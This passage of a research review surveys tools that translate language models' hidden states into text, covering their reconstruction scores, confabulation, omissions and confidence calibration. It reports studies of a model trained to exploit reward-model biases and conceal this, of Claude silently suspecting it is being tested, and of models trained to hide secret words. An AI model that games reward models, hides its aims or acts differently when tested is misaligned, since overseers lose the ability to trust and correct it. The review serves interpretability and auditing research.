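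The reconstruction loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers gradually began producing garbled text while their scores kept rising. A further penalty discourages this by keeping the verbalizer's choice of words close to what it was after the warm start.

The finished systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Their descriptions became more informative during reinforcement learning, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 supported the right answer 83% of the time at first and 86% at the end. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes results from a similar system that Chalnev developed independently. That system's descriptions identified the correct state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time,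 but linear probes classified the same states better. A description can evidently identify a state without stating the facts a user wants to know.

The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit and related words in the description to fit a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's state. When the added vector was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time. This is evidence that the state held a plan for the rhyme and that the description captured part of it.

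### What auditors found with these descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method in an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The target then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. The auditor, an AI agent that could question the target and use tools, won if it discovered that the target knew it was exploiting known flaws in reward models.

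Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work for general readers, reports that auditors without access to the target's training data won 12 to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. The descriptions helped auditors find the common cause of the odd behaviours but did not help them find many more of the behaviours themselves. The descriptions also gave no advantage to auditors who could search the documents from the first stage of training, because a search for "reward model" found the invented study almost immediately.

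Another kind of evidence comes from an investigation into why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its hidden states mentioned the language long before the model used it, and in one case before the user's message contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so they could confirm the cause without relying on the descriptions.

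Anthropic also used the method to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The descriptions showed such signs on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model represented, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect the suspicion. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the measured rate. They also took a vector associated with being tested and added it to the model's hidden states, which raised the rate. Subtracting the vector lowered it. These results support comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

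### How the readers differ from a stitching layer

All these designs keep the target model frozen, as stitching keeps the sender frozen. They differ in what happens on the receiving side:

| Design | Trained part | What training aims for | Do sender and receiver share weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task-loss matching | A small map, usually linear | Correct labels | Usually not |
| Stitching, direct matching | A small map, usually linear | The receiver's usual hidden states | Usually not |
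| Patchscopes and SelfIE | None, or a linear map between different models | No training, or matching the reader's states | Usually |
| LatentQA | The reader | Correct answers | At the start |
| Activation Oracles | Corrections throughout the reader | Correct answers and nearby text | At the start |
| Natural language autoencoders | Verbalizer and reconstructor | The target's own hidden state | At the start |

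LatentQA and Activation Oracles correspond to task-loss matching, except that they train the receiver instead of the map. A natural language autoencoder is closer to direct matching, because its loss compares two vectors and needs no labels after the warm start. But its signal passes through two trained language models and several hundred words of text, whereas direct matching uses a single matrix.

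The number of trained weights doesn't reliably indicate what the trained part can do. A linear stitching layer between two states of 4,096 numbers has 16.8 million weights, far more than the correction to any one matrix in an Activation Oracle. But the layer can only rotate, stretch and mix the numbers it receives. The oracle's corrections act throughout a network that already encodes a great deal of information about the world, so a small change can redirect abilities that no linear map has.

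### Why shared weights help

If the reader is a copy of the target, both models use the same coordinates, so the reader's later layers can use the target's states without undoing a rotation or reordering. However, the state usually enters the reader near the start, even though it comes from a middle or late layer of the target. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reader can still use it because each layer adds its result to the same residual stream, which would keep the encoding roughly the same from layer to layer.

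Fraser-Taliente and colleagues handle the mismatch in depth partly by making the inserted vector much longer than a word embedding. They suspect that the early layers then barely change its direction, so it reaches the layers that can interpret it almost intact. If so, the verbalizer relies directly on weights it shares with the target. In informal trials, adding a trained linear map before the verbalizer improved results only slightly, as expected if the target and verbalizer already use the same coordinates.

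The weights don't have to be identical. The oracles in the hidden-word test had never trained on states from the fine-tuned targets. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that a natural language autoencoder also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model. Reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model tested. When they gave the autoencoder the difference between a fine-tuned model's states and the original's, its descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the hidden-word models.

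Karvonen and colleagues cite a study by Belinda Li and others in which models explained their own internal computations better than a different model could. But better training can outweigh the advantage of sharing weights with the model being described. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a reader built on Qwen3-4B described the states of larger models better than readers built from those models. The smaller reader also used a different training method, so the result doesn't show that sharing weights is useless. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses stitching, with a map in front of the reader that converts directions from another model's hidden states into the reader's coordinates.

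### Why a stronger reader can supply more of the answer

A powerful reader makes it harder to tell what the hidden state contained. Barez and colleagues point out that if only a complex probe can predict a property, the state may encode that property in a complicated form, or the probe may be computing it from other information in the state.

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took a hidden state for a country's name from GPT-J, an open language model, and asked a copy of the model, with no further training, to name the country's currency. The copy was right 51% of the time, compared with 18% for a linear probe. For a company's chief executive, the figures were 48% and 5%. The comparison favoured the copy, which got credit if any choice of insertion layer produced the answer within 20 tokens, while the probe had one guess and, for some tasks, very few training examples. Even with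 fairer scoring, the copy could recall the yen from a state that contained only "Japan", which a linear probe could not do unless it had learned the connection from its examples. The copy's higher score is therefore weak evidence that the currency was in the state.

SelfIE's relevance score also doesn't distinguish between a word the hidden state contained and one the reader inferred from it. The score measures how much a word depends on the state. "Yen" would get a high score even if the state contained only "Japan", because the reader would not have written "yen" without that state.

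The copy in this example could add the currency without extra training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their trained verbalizer could likewise infer more than a state encodes and describe things that are not in it. They consider linear probes less prone to this because a linear operation can do so little by itself.

Shared weights can make the problem worse, because a reader that starts as a copy of the target also inherits what the target has learned. In the auditing game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the verbalizer from the misbehaving model itself. The text they used to train the verbalizer never mentioned the invented Oxford study, but the misbehaving model had already learned about it. Some of the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned the study by name. The target's states may have contained the name, or they may have contained only a hint of reward-model bias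 that led the verbalizer to produce the name from its own weights. Either would help an auditor, but only the first would count as reading the name from the target's hidden states. A verbalizer that started from the ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5 would not have learned about the study, so any mention of it would have had to come from the states.

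## Whose knowledge does a reader's answer express?

Suppose a target model processes the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz". A learned reader gets the target's hidden states and the question "Which country is this person from?", and correctly answers "Pakistan". The answer could have come from any of three sources:

- **The target's knowledge.** The target learned about Aziz in training and recalled the country as it processed the name, so the hidden states encode "Pakistan".
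- **The input text.** If the sentence had continued "and I come from Pakistan", the hidden states would preserve those words and the reader could recover them.
- **The reader's knowledge.** The hidden states convey only the name, and the reader guesses Pakistan because the name is common there.

Only the first source provides privileged information. In the other two cases, anyone with the text could do what the reader does. To tell the sources apart, a researcher can keep the country out of the text and teach the target something unexpected, such as that Aziz comes from France:

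| Source of the answer | Text mentions Pakistan | Text gives only the name | Only the name, and the target has learned "France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's knowledge | Pakistan | Pakistan | France |
| Input text | Pakistan | No answer | No answer |
| Reader's knowledge | Pakistan | Pakistan | Pakistan |

In experiments by Li and colleagues, readers reported facts that the target had never learned. The experiments were part of a larger study of these three sources.

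### Answers from the text alone

Li and colleagues began with a test from earlier work on learned readers. The target processes a short text about, for example, a country, and the reader has to name the country's currency. In other questions, the reader has to name a food's place of origin, an athlete's sport or position, the company that developed a product, or the constellation a star belongs to. The trained reader used the LatentQA method, and Llama 3.1 8B served as both target and reader.

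They compared this reader with two baselines that had no hidden states to work from when they answered. In the first, an ordinary copy of Llama got the original text and the question. In the second, it got a reconstruction of the text. To produce the reconstructions, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to recover a text from the hidden states at layer 15. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

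| Question | Trained reader | Original text | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| Country of a food | 45 | 58 | 59 |
| Athlete's position | 66 | 59 | 58 |
| Athlete's sport | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| Maker of a product | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| Constellation of a star | 41 | 43 | 42 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 64 |

With Ministral 8B in place of Llama, the original text alone scored 68%, compared with 61% for the trained reader. Patchscopes, which uses an untrained reader, averaged 38% with Llama and 27% with Ministral.

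The reconstructions in the table used the states for every token. When the model had only the last token's state, it kept the sentence's structure but lost the details. For example, it changed "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" to "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Even so, answers based on these poor reconstructions matched Patchscopes, which also uses one state, on about half of the question types.

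The trained reader never saw the text, so it must at least have learned from the hidden states which country or athlete the text was about. But the target and reader were copies of one model and knew the same facts, so the test couldn't show whose knowledge an answer came from. A high score on such questions is therefore no evidence of privileged information. The trained reader's lead on athletes might be a sign of such information, but it might also come from the scoring, which counted only the first 20 tokens and so penalised the ordinary model's longer answers.

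A reader's answer can also come from the question. Li and colleagues added wrong suggestions to some questions about a New Zealand coin. The trained reader accepted the claim that the currency must be the shekel, but it rejected a tentative suggestion of the forint and named the New Zealand dollar.

### Text inversion in later readers

In the second route, which researchers now call text inversion, the reader recovers the words near a hidden state and answers from them. Activation Oracles are especially prone to this because most of their training examples ask for nearby text. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* gives an example in which a model backtracks while solving a problem. If the text just before that point mentions modular arithmetic, an oracle may report that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. The oracle could have produced this apparent report on the model's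 thinking from the nearby words, which a person could have read directly. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the apparent successes of the public Qwen3 oracles to text inversion. It adds that an oracle can sometimes answer from its own knowledge.

Karvonen and colleagues knew that an oracle given the states for a whole passage could easily answer their yes-or-no training questions by text inversion, so they gave it a single state in two-thirds of those examples. *Building Better Activation Oracles* constructs training examples that text inversion can't solve. Training on these examples made the oracles' answers somewhat less vague and less prone to hallucination.

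*Faithful Activation Verbalization* instead makes text recovery an explicit step. One model turns a hidden state into text without seeing any question, and a separate model answers the question from that text alone. The question therefore can't influence what the first model writes, and a user can inspect the text. However, the second model can still add its own knowledge to the answer.

### Facts that only the target has learned

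Li and colleagues next gave the target knowledge that the reader lacked. They invented 72 people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target, but not the reader, on these 36,000 texts. In the test, called PersonaQA, the target processed "My name is" followed by one of the names, and the reader had to supply each fact about that person.

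PersonaQA has three versions. In the original, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, each person has facts that belonged to someone else, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, all the names and facts are invented, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when Llama is both target and reader. "Text only" is again an ordinary model that gets the name and the question but no hidden states.

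| Version and method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, text only | 36 | 13 | 0 | 9 | 22 | 11 |
| Original, Patchscopes | 17 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 40 | 42 |
| Original, trained reader | 72 | 19 | 1 | 33 | 29 | 42 |
| Shuffled, text only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Shuffled, Patchscopes | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 24 | 27 |
| Shuffled, trained reader | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 1 |

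On the fantasy version, every method scored zero on every question. But when Li and colleagues prompted the target directly, it recalled between 50% and 92% of the facts, depending on their kind.

The trained reader scored 72% for countries, but its score dropped to 3% when the facts no longer fitted the names. With Ministral, it dropped from 100% to 1%. Without these drops, the 72% would look like successful reading, since the target had learned those countries and the reader did far better than the text-only model.

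Li and colleagues then compared the answers about the shuffled target with the original, stereotypical facts. The trained reader scored 94% on countries. So when the target had learned that Aziz was French, the reader's answer would usually still have been Pakistan. This matches the bottom row of the first table and is a clear case of confabulation, because the reader output its own guess as if it were a fact about the target.

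Guessing is a simpler explanation for Patchscopes' scores of 24% on shuffled sports and 27% on shuffled board games. There are few popular sports and board games, and Patchscopes got credit if any of its 32 attempts, one per insertion layer, contained the answer. An ordinary Llama with 32 attempts and no hidden states scored 19% on both.

In a related experiment with Patchscopes, the reader had to describe a person from the target's hidden state for the person's name. When only the target had learned the shuffled facts, accuracy was 2 to 3%, about the same as with a target that had never learned them. When both models had learned the facts, accuracy rose to 19 to 35%. The reader evidently had to learn a fact before it could report it, but if the reader has learned the fact, a correct answer doesn't show that the target has learned it too.

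### Did the hidden states contain the facts?

A low score on PersonaQA can mean that the reader failed or that the hidden states didn't contain the answer. A model's weights can store Mohammad Aziz's favourite board game without the model retrieving it every time his name comes up. A reader given only the hidden states for "My name is Mohammad Aziz" can report the game only if the target model retrieved it at that point.

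Li and colleagues checked this with linear probes on a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people, where each question had up to ten possible answers. They trained the probes on 160 people and tested them on the other 40. Accuracy ranged from 18% to 38%, not far above guessing. The states may therefore have contained little information about the facts, at least in a form a linear probe could use.

The fantasy version is also a harsh test because a reader that has never encountered the word "Veloria" would have to spell it from a vector that may be decodable only by the target's later layers. The shuffled version avoids this problem because every answer is a word the reader has already encountered.

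Karvonen and colleagues used the shuffled version in their reply. The original dataset wasn't public, so they built their own, with 100 people and 50,000 texts. They trained their oracles only on the original models' hidden states, then applied them to copies that had learned the invented facts. For the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained reader to about 14% with one trained on the full range of tasks. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%.

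Guessing probably can't explain all of this. Many of the answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, and stereotypes about names didn't help. But shuffling doesn't change how common each answer is, so a reader that always answered "football" would still sometimes be right. To measure the guessing directly, one could run the same oracle on the same names with hidden states from the original model, which never learned the facts.

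The Haiku result is harder to attribute to broader training, because narrower training did about as well on that model. The researchers also trained Haiku's oracle differently, adjusting all its weights and using states from a single middle layer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the higher score may be due to these differences in the oracle's training or to the way Haiku learned the facts.

They also found that the targets' knowledge was brittle, which they take as a sign that the hidden states may not represent the facts robustly. After fine-tuning, the targets correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. The oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes-or-no questions than the targets did. The states may have held information that the targets couldn't use to answer yes-or-no questions,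 and the oracles had trained on hundreds of thousands of such questions.

The weak probes and the brittle knowledge make PersonaQA a poor test of how much a reader can extract. The confabulation is still a fault, because whatever the hidden states contained, the reader that Li and colleagues trained named the stereotypical country when it could have answered that it found none.

### The same text with different targets

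A secret word makes a better test if the target needs it all the time. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran a hidden-word test on three fine-tuned versions of each of four open models, with "moon", "ship" and "snow" as the secret words. They used the existing natural language autoencoder for each original model, without further training, and gave all three versions the same prompts, none of which contained a secret word.

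For the tokens that all three versions shared, the descriptions named the version's own secret word at 12 to 25% of positions and another version's word at 2.8% at most. The text and the reader were the same each time, so only the target's hidden states can explain the difference. This is the top row of the first table, where the answer changes with what the target has learned.

The result is stronger evidence of privileged information than anything in PersonaQA, although it covers only three words, and the descriptions left the word out at most positions. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that in tests of this kind, fine-tuning a model for one narrow purpose may leave unusually clear traces in its hidden states. The results probably differ from PersonaQA's because a model has to represent its secret word to give hints about it, but it can process the name Mohammad Aziz without representing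 anything about board games.

### Does the reader have to be a copy of its target?

A reader's knowledge would be easier to tell apart from the target's if the reader were a different model, because the two would overlap less. Li and colleagues tried this by training Ministral to read Llama's hidden states. Accuracy on questions about currencies fell from 79% with a Llama reader to 0% with Ministral. Ministral's best score on any question type was 20%, on questions about which sport an athlete plays.

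The answers were fluent but had little to do with the text. For a passage about paella in the Balearic Islands, the Ministral reader named Japan as the country of origin. For a passage about a battalion in Vietnam, it described a new species of butterfly from Australia. It did better on questions like those in its training data, where it often got the general topic right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate and don't claim that reading across model families is impossible.

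A later system suggests that training was indeed the problem. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) puts a trained adapter in front of a Qwen reader with 4 billion weights. The adapter turns one hidden state from another model into a series of vectors that the reader takes in place of word embeddings, so each state becomes a soft prompt. It is far more powerful than a linear stitching layer, with about 241 million weights of its own. Training has two stages:

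1. The reader stays frozen while the adapter learns to make it reproduce the text that the target had processed.
2. The adapter and a set of small corrections to the reader learn together to answer questions about the text.

Skipping the first stage lowered every score. The Ministral reader had no such stage, which may be part of the reason it failed.

The Qwen reader worked with targets from the Llama, Gemma and Yi families. On Llama's hidden states, its answers scored 0.369 for closeness in meaning to the correct ones. A Llama reader trained the same way scored 0.379, and readers built from Llama with the LatentQA and Activation Oracle methods scored 0.370 and 0.362. The researchers also froze the corrections that a Qwen reader had learned with one target and trained only a new adapter for another. Scores dropped slightly on Llama's states and did not drop on Qwen's own.

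When tested with its corrections in place but no information from the adapter, the reader still did fairly well on classification questions, where it could rely on patterns from training. It did much worse at retrieving facts and summarising the text, so on those tasks the adapter was conveying information specific to the input.

All the questions are about the text that the target had processed, such as the profession of a person it mentions. The results therefore show that one model family can recover text from another's hidden states, but not that it can report what the other model knows or is doing. The first stage of training also gives the reader direct practice in text inversion.

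### Why a copy has an advantage

The best-known evidence in favour of copies comes from a separate study led by Belinda Li, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Her team trained several readers on the same target, Llama 3.1 8B. Each reader received a direction from the target's hidden states and had to describe the kind of text in which that direction is active, such as city names. The training descriptions came from existing interpretability tools.

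The first column below scores, out of 100, how closely the readers' descriptions of new directions matched the reference descriptions. The second column comes from a harder test, in which readers trained only on single directions had to describe whole hidden states. It measures how well another model could use the description to predict where in a text the target's states would point the same way.

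| Reader | Single directions | Whole hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, a copy of the target | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, the previous version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, connecting map trained from scratch | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, connecting map fitted beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Untrained copy, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The copy did better than the much larger Llama 70B and the model from another family. But the previous version of Llama did just as well as the copy, so the reader doesn't have to be an exact copy. Much of the advantage seems to come from shared coordinates. The 70B reader needed a linear map to convert the target's vectors to its own width. When Belinda Li and colleagues first fitted this map by direct matching, most of the gap on single directions closed, and the score on whole hidden states nearly tripled.

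The copy also needed fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training data, it reached 71% of its final score on single directions, while Qwen reached 35% of its own. One disadvantage of using a different model is therefore that it needs more training data, and reference descriptions are expensive to produce.

In two further tests, the readers had to predict how the output of the target, Qwen3 8B, would change. In the first, the researchers replaced part of the target's hidden state with one from a different sentence, for example swapping Paris for Rome in a sentence about capitals. The Qwen reader predicted the outcome exactly in 64% of cases and a Llama reader in 54%. In the second, the target answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the readers had to predict what would happen without the hint. The Qwen reader was exactly right 83% of the time and the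 Llama reader 58%. Without training, the Qwen reader was exactly right 5% of the time on the first test and 9% on the second.

Of these two tests, the copy had the larger lead on the one with hints, where the reader gets no hidden states, only the text of the question and the hint. Shared coordinates therefore can't explain the lead. Shared knowledge can, because a Qwen reader that works out how it would answer without the hint will often be right about another Qwen model. Belinda Li and colleagues call the advantage privileged access, but on this test a copy could gain it by answering from its own knowledge, which is the same as the target's.

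A reader that relies on its own knowledge gives the right answer only while the two models agree. Once someone fine-tunes the target to answer that Aziz is French, a copy of the original model that relies on its own knowledge will get the target's answer wrong.

Giving the reader the same fine-tuning as the target can make its answers worse. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles fine-tuned on the same hidden concept as their targets. They failed to name the concept, usually while answering confidently, although an oracle built from the model before this fine-tuning could name it. A linear probe could find the concept inside the fine-tuned oracle, and disabling some of the oracle's middle and later layers restored the correct answer, so the information had reached it. The fine-tuning had probably trained the model never to say the word, and this carried over to the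 oracle. The accompanying paper of the same name (2026) also trained probes on the targets' own hidden states to identify which of five concepts each had learned. These probes kept working under prompts and training conditions they hadn't been fitted to, so the concept was available in the targets' states.

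## Can a reader meet its training goal and still mislead?

Natural language autoencoders train to make hidden states easy to rebuild, and Activation Oracles train on questions with known answers. A reader can do well at either task and still invent details, leave out something the state contains, or express the same confidence in right and wrong answers.

### False details despite good reconstruction

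*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a description can contain enough information to identify a hidden state and still be wrong about it. Suppose a verbalizer described every passage about dogs as being about cats, and vice versa. The reconstructor, which trains alongside it, could learn to swap them back and reconstruct the hidden states perfectly. A stitching layer does something similar when it turns clusters of random noise into correct labels.

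Real autoencoders do better than this, but many of the claims in their descriptions are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims and checked them against the text. The text supported 64% of the claims about its theme, for example that it concerned historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. It supported 28% of the claims that named an entity, such as a historical figure, and 24% of those about details, such as quotations. Most of the false claims still fit the text's subject.

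The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training. There was some reason to expect it to fall, because deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on how true descriptions must be for good reconstruction. The researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Claude wrote the warm-start descriptions for the control in the usual way, but for the other autoencoder it had to make every statement false while keeping it related to the text. For a passage about Latin American textile art, for instance, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

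| | Control | Started on false descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder almost caught up in reconstruction, but 99.3% of its claims about the text were still false. The researchers call such claims "implausible" rather than false, because a claim that is false about the text might conceivably be true about the model's computation.

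A few accurate details may be enough to earn most of the score. Even when instructed to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly. Another autoencoder, started only on the paragraph about the last token, reached 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in regular ways that the reconstructor can learn to decode.

Training did remove additions that had nothing to do with the hidden state. In one run, every warm-start description ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, and that sentence disappeared within 100 of about 780 training steps. In another, Claude expressed a love of Carthage throughout the descriptions. The share of descriptions that mentioned the city fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. The descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so words that didn't vary with the state wasted space. Training can still keep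 a false claim if the claim varies with the state.

These results come from one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, while Anthropic's own run on that model used five times as many. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 made far more true claims but explained less of the variance (0.61). So the reconstruction score is a poor guide to whether claims are true, both between systems and within one.

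Lek and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, 76 to 93% of the claims had no support in the text. These percentages probably overstate how many claims were false, because a claim about what the model expects next counts as unsupported even if it is accurate. Lek and colleagues also trained three autoencoders, and unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved.

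The descriptions became more useful over the same period. Lek and colleagues used pairs of texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Another model answered a question about one text, using either that text's description or its partner's. After the warm start, the text's own description typically made the correct answer two to three times as probable as the partner's did. A few hundred training steps later, the ratio was between three and eleven. The descriptions therefore carried more specific information about the text, but they also made more claims it didn't support.

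One reason for the false details may be that the hidden state often lacks the true ones. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) took descriptions from one of the released autoencoders and changed one claim at a time to a false alternative. Only about 2% of 1,517 changes made the reconstruction detectably worse. That figure is a lower bound, since in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the state only 28% of the time. But a linear probe recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject. The verbalizer seems to fill the gaps with details that fit the theme.

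*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a related weakness. Its test uses the autoencoder's own reconstructor to determine which of two accounts better matches a hidden state. The right account beat accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same account with one claim changed to something not in the conversation, the right account won 60.2% of 35 comparisons. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that is not clearly better than chance. The test assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true, but many of these descriptions contain false details, so some comparisons may have been between two false accounts.

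Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training goal. Let μ(z) be the average of all the states that could have produced the description z, with every state scaled to length 1. The lowest squared error that any reconstructor can expect is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

Suppose a state points left, right, up or down, each with equal probability. The description "horizontal" is true and useful, since it rules out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, so the expected error is 2, the same as with no description, and the verbalizer gets no reward.

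An alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy could be either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" shows that it is "right". Compared with ordinary autoencoders, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, another open model. The descriptions remained about as useful, but most of their claims were still unsupported.

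*Faithful Activation Verbalization* presents a two-step method that keeps the description separate from the question. The method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of a text's gist than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of its details.

### Concepts that an oracle learns to leave out

An omission is harder for an auditor to notice than a false detail, because there is no statement to check. The clearest cases are the oracles in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that could not name the secret word of the model they were trained on.

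The targets were versions of Qwen3-8B that hid the words "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". The researchers trained a separate oracle on each target's hidden states, using the standard recipe for Activation Oracles. One might expect such an oracle to become a specialist in its target. The opposite happened:

| Oracle trained on hidden states from | Named the word | Named it or came close |
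|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for targets that gave hints and were trained only on the word game. Targets that had learned to refuse questions about the word were harder for every oracle, and the gaps were smaller.

Training on a fine-tuned model can't by itself explain the difference between 71% and 35%, because both groups of oracles trained on one. The researchers also built a target that hid both "leaf" and "moon". The leaf oracles gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the moon oracles did the reverse. The blind spot therefore depends on what the oracle trained on, so one oracle can read a target that another can only partly read.

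The word could still be decoded from inside the oracle, and removing the oracle's trained corrections from layers 18 to 23 raised the word's probability the most.

The cause is less clear. According to the paper's training details, every oracle started from the original Qwen3-8B and was trained on the same questions, with only the hidden states differing. In that case, an oracle may have learned to ignore the word because all the training states contained a trace of it, but it was never the answer. Elsewhere, the paper describes an oracle as a fine-tuned copy of its target. The target never outputs the word, and such a copy could have inherited that behavior.

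An auditor can avoid this blind spot by using an oracle that has never trained on the suspect model, since the general oracle did best. Torrielli and colleagues used natural language autoencoders on models with secret words, and these also worked without training on those models. Training on fine-tuned models doesn't always harm a reader, however. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained an autoencoder further on the differences between fine-tuned and original models, and it became better at revealing words that were not part of that training. They did not report whether it became worse at revealing words that were part of it.

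Autoencoders also leave things out. In the auditing game with the misbehaving version of Claude Haiku 3.5, descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias. Descriptions from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model never did, although they often mentioned individual biases. Dingeto found omissions under more controlled conditions, using small models and texts built from templates so that the correct content was known. Some facts were 55 to 72% decodable from the target, but the verbalizers' descriptions stated them correctly only 15 to 26% of the time. An omission from a description is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state lacks the information.

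### Confidence that says nothing about accuracy

False answers would do less harm if the reader showed when it was guessing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested this on the secret-word task with four oracles. Combining 20 secret words, 100 messages to the target and three questions to the oracle gave 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. The oracle received the target's hidden states for the last ten tokens of the message. No message or question contained the word, so an oracle without the states could be right at most one time in twenty.

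They compared five ways of measuring confidence:

- **Written number.** The oracle answers, then rates its confidence from 0 to 100.
- **Answer probability.** The confidence is the probability the oracle gave to the tokens of its answer.
- **Agreement.** The oracle answers 20 times with some randomness, and the confidence is the share of the most common answer.
- **Fixed labels.** The researchers read off the probability that the oracle would rate its confidence "very high", out of five labels.
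- **Forced choice.** The researchers compute the oracle's probability for each of the 20 candidate words and take the highest.

The first number in each cell below is the calibration error. To compute it, the researchers sort the answers into ten groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The second number is the AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A perfect method would have a calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 1. Confidence unrelated to correctness gives an AUROC of 0.5.

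| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.58, 0.52 | 0.75, 0.40 | 0.78, 0.50 | 0.56, 0.53 |
| Answer probability | 0.26, 0.84 | 0.13, 0.84 | 0.04, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.91 |
| Agreement | 0.06, 0.83 | 0.15, 0.85 | 0.18, 0.72 | 0.13, 0.89 |
| Fixed labels | 0.43, 0.81 | 0.07, 0.78 | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.09, 0.81 |
| Forced choice | 0.08, 0.94 | 0.08, 0.94 | 0.09, 0.92 | 0.13, 0.96 |

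The confidence scores that the oracles write are not a useful guide to whether their answers are right. The Gemma 2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right 21.7% of the time, which gives a calibration error of 0.783. The Qwen3.6 oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

The other methods show that the oracles do hold information about their own accuracy. Forced choice also raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. Almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the candidates. Instead, the oracle wrote words such as "secret" or "password", or nothing. With forced choice, it picked the correct word for a third to a half of these samples.

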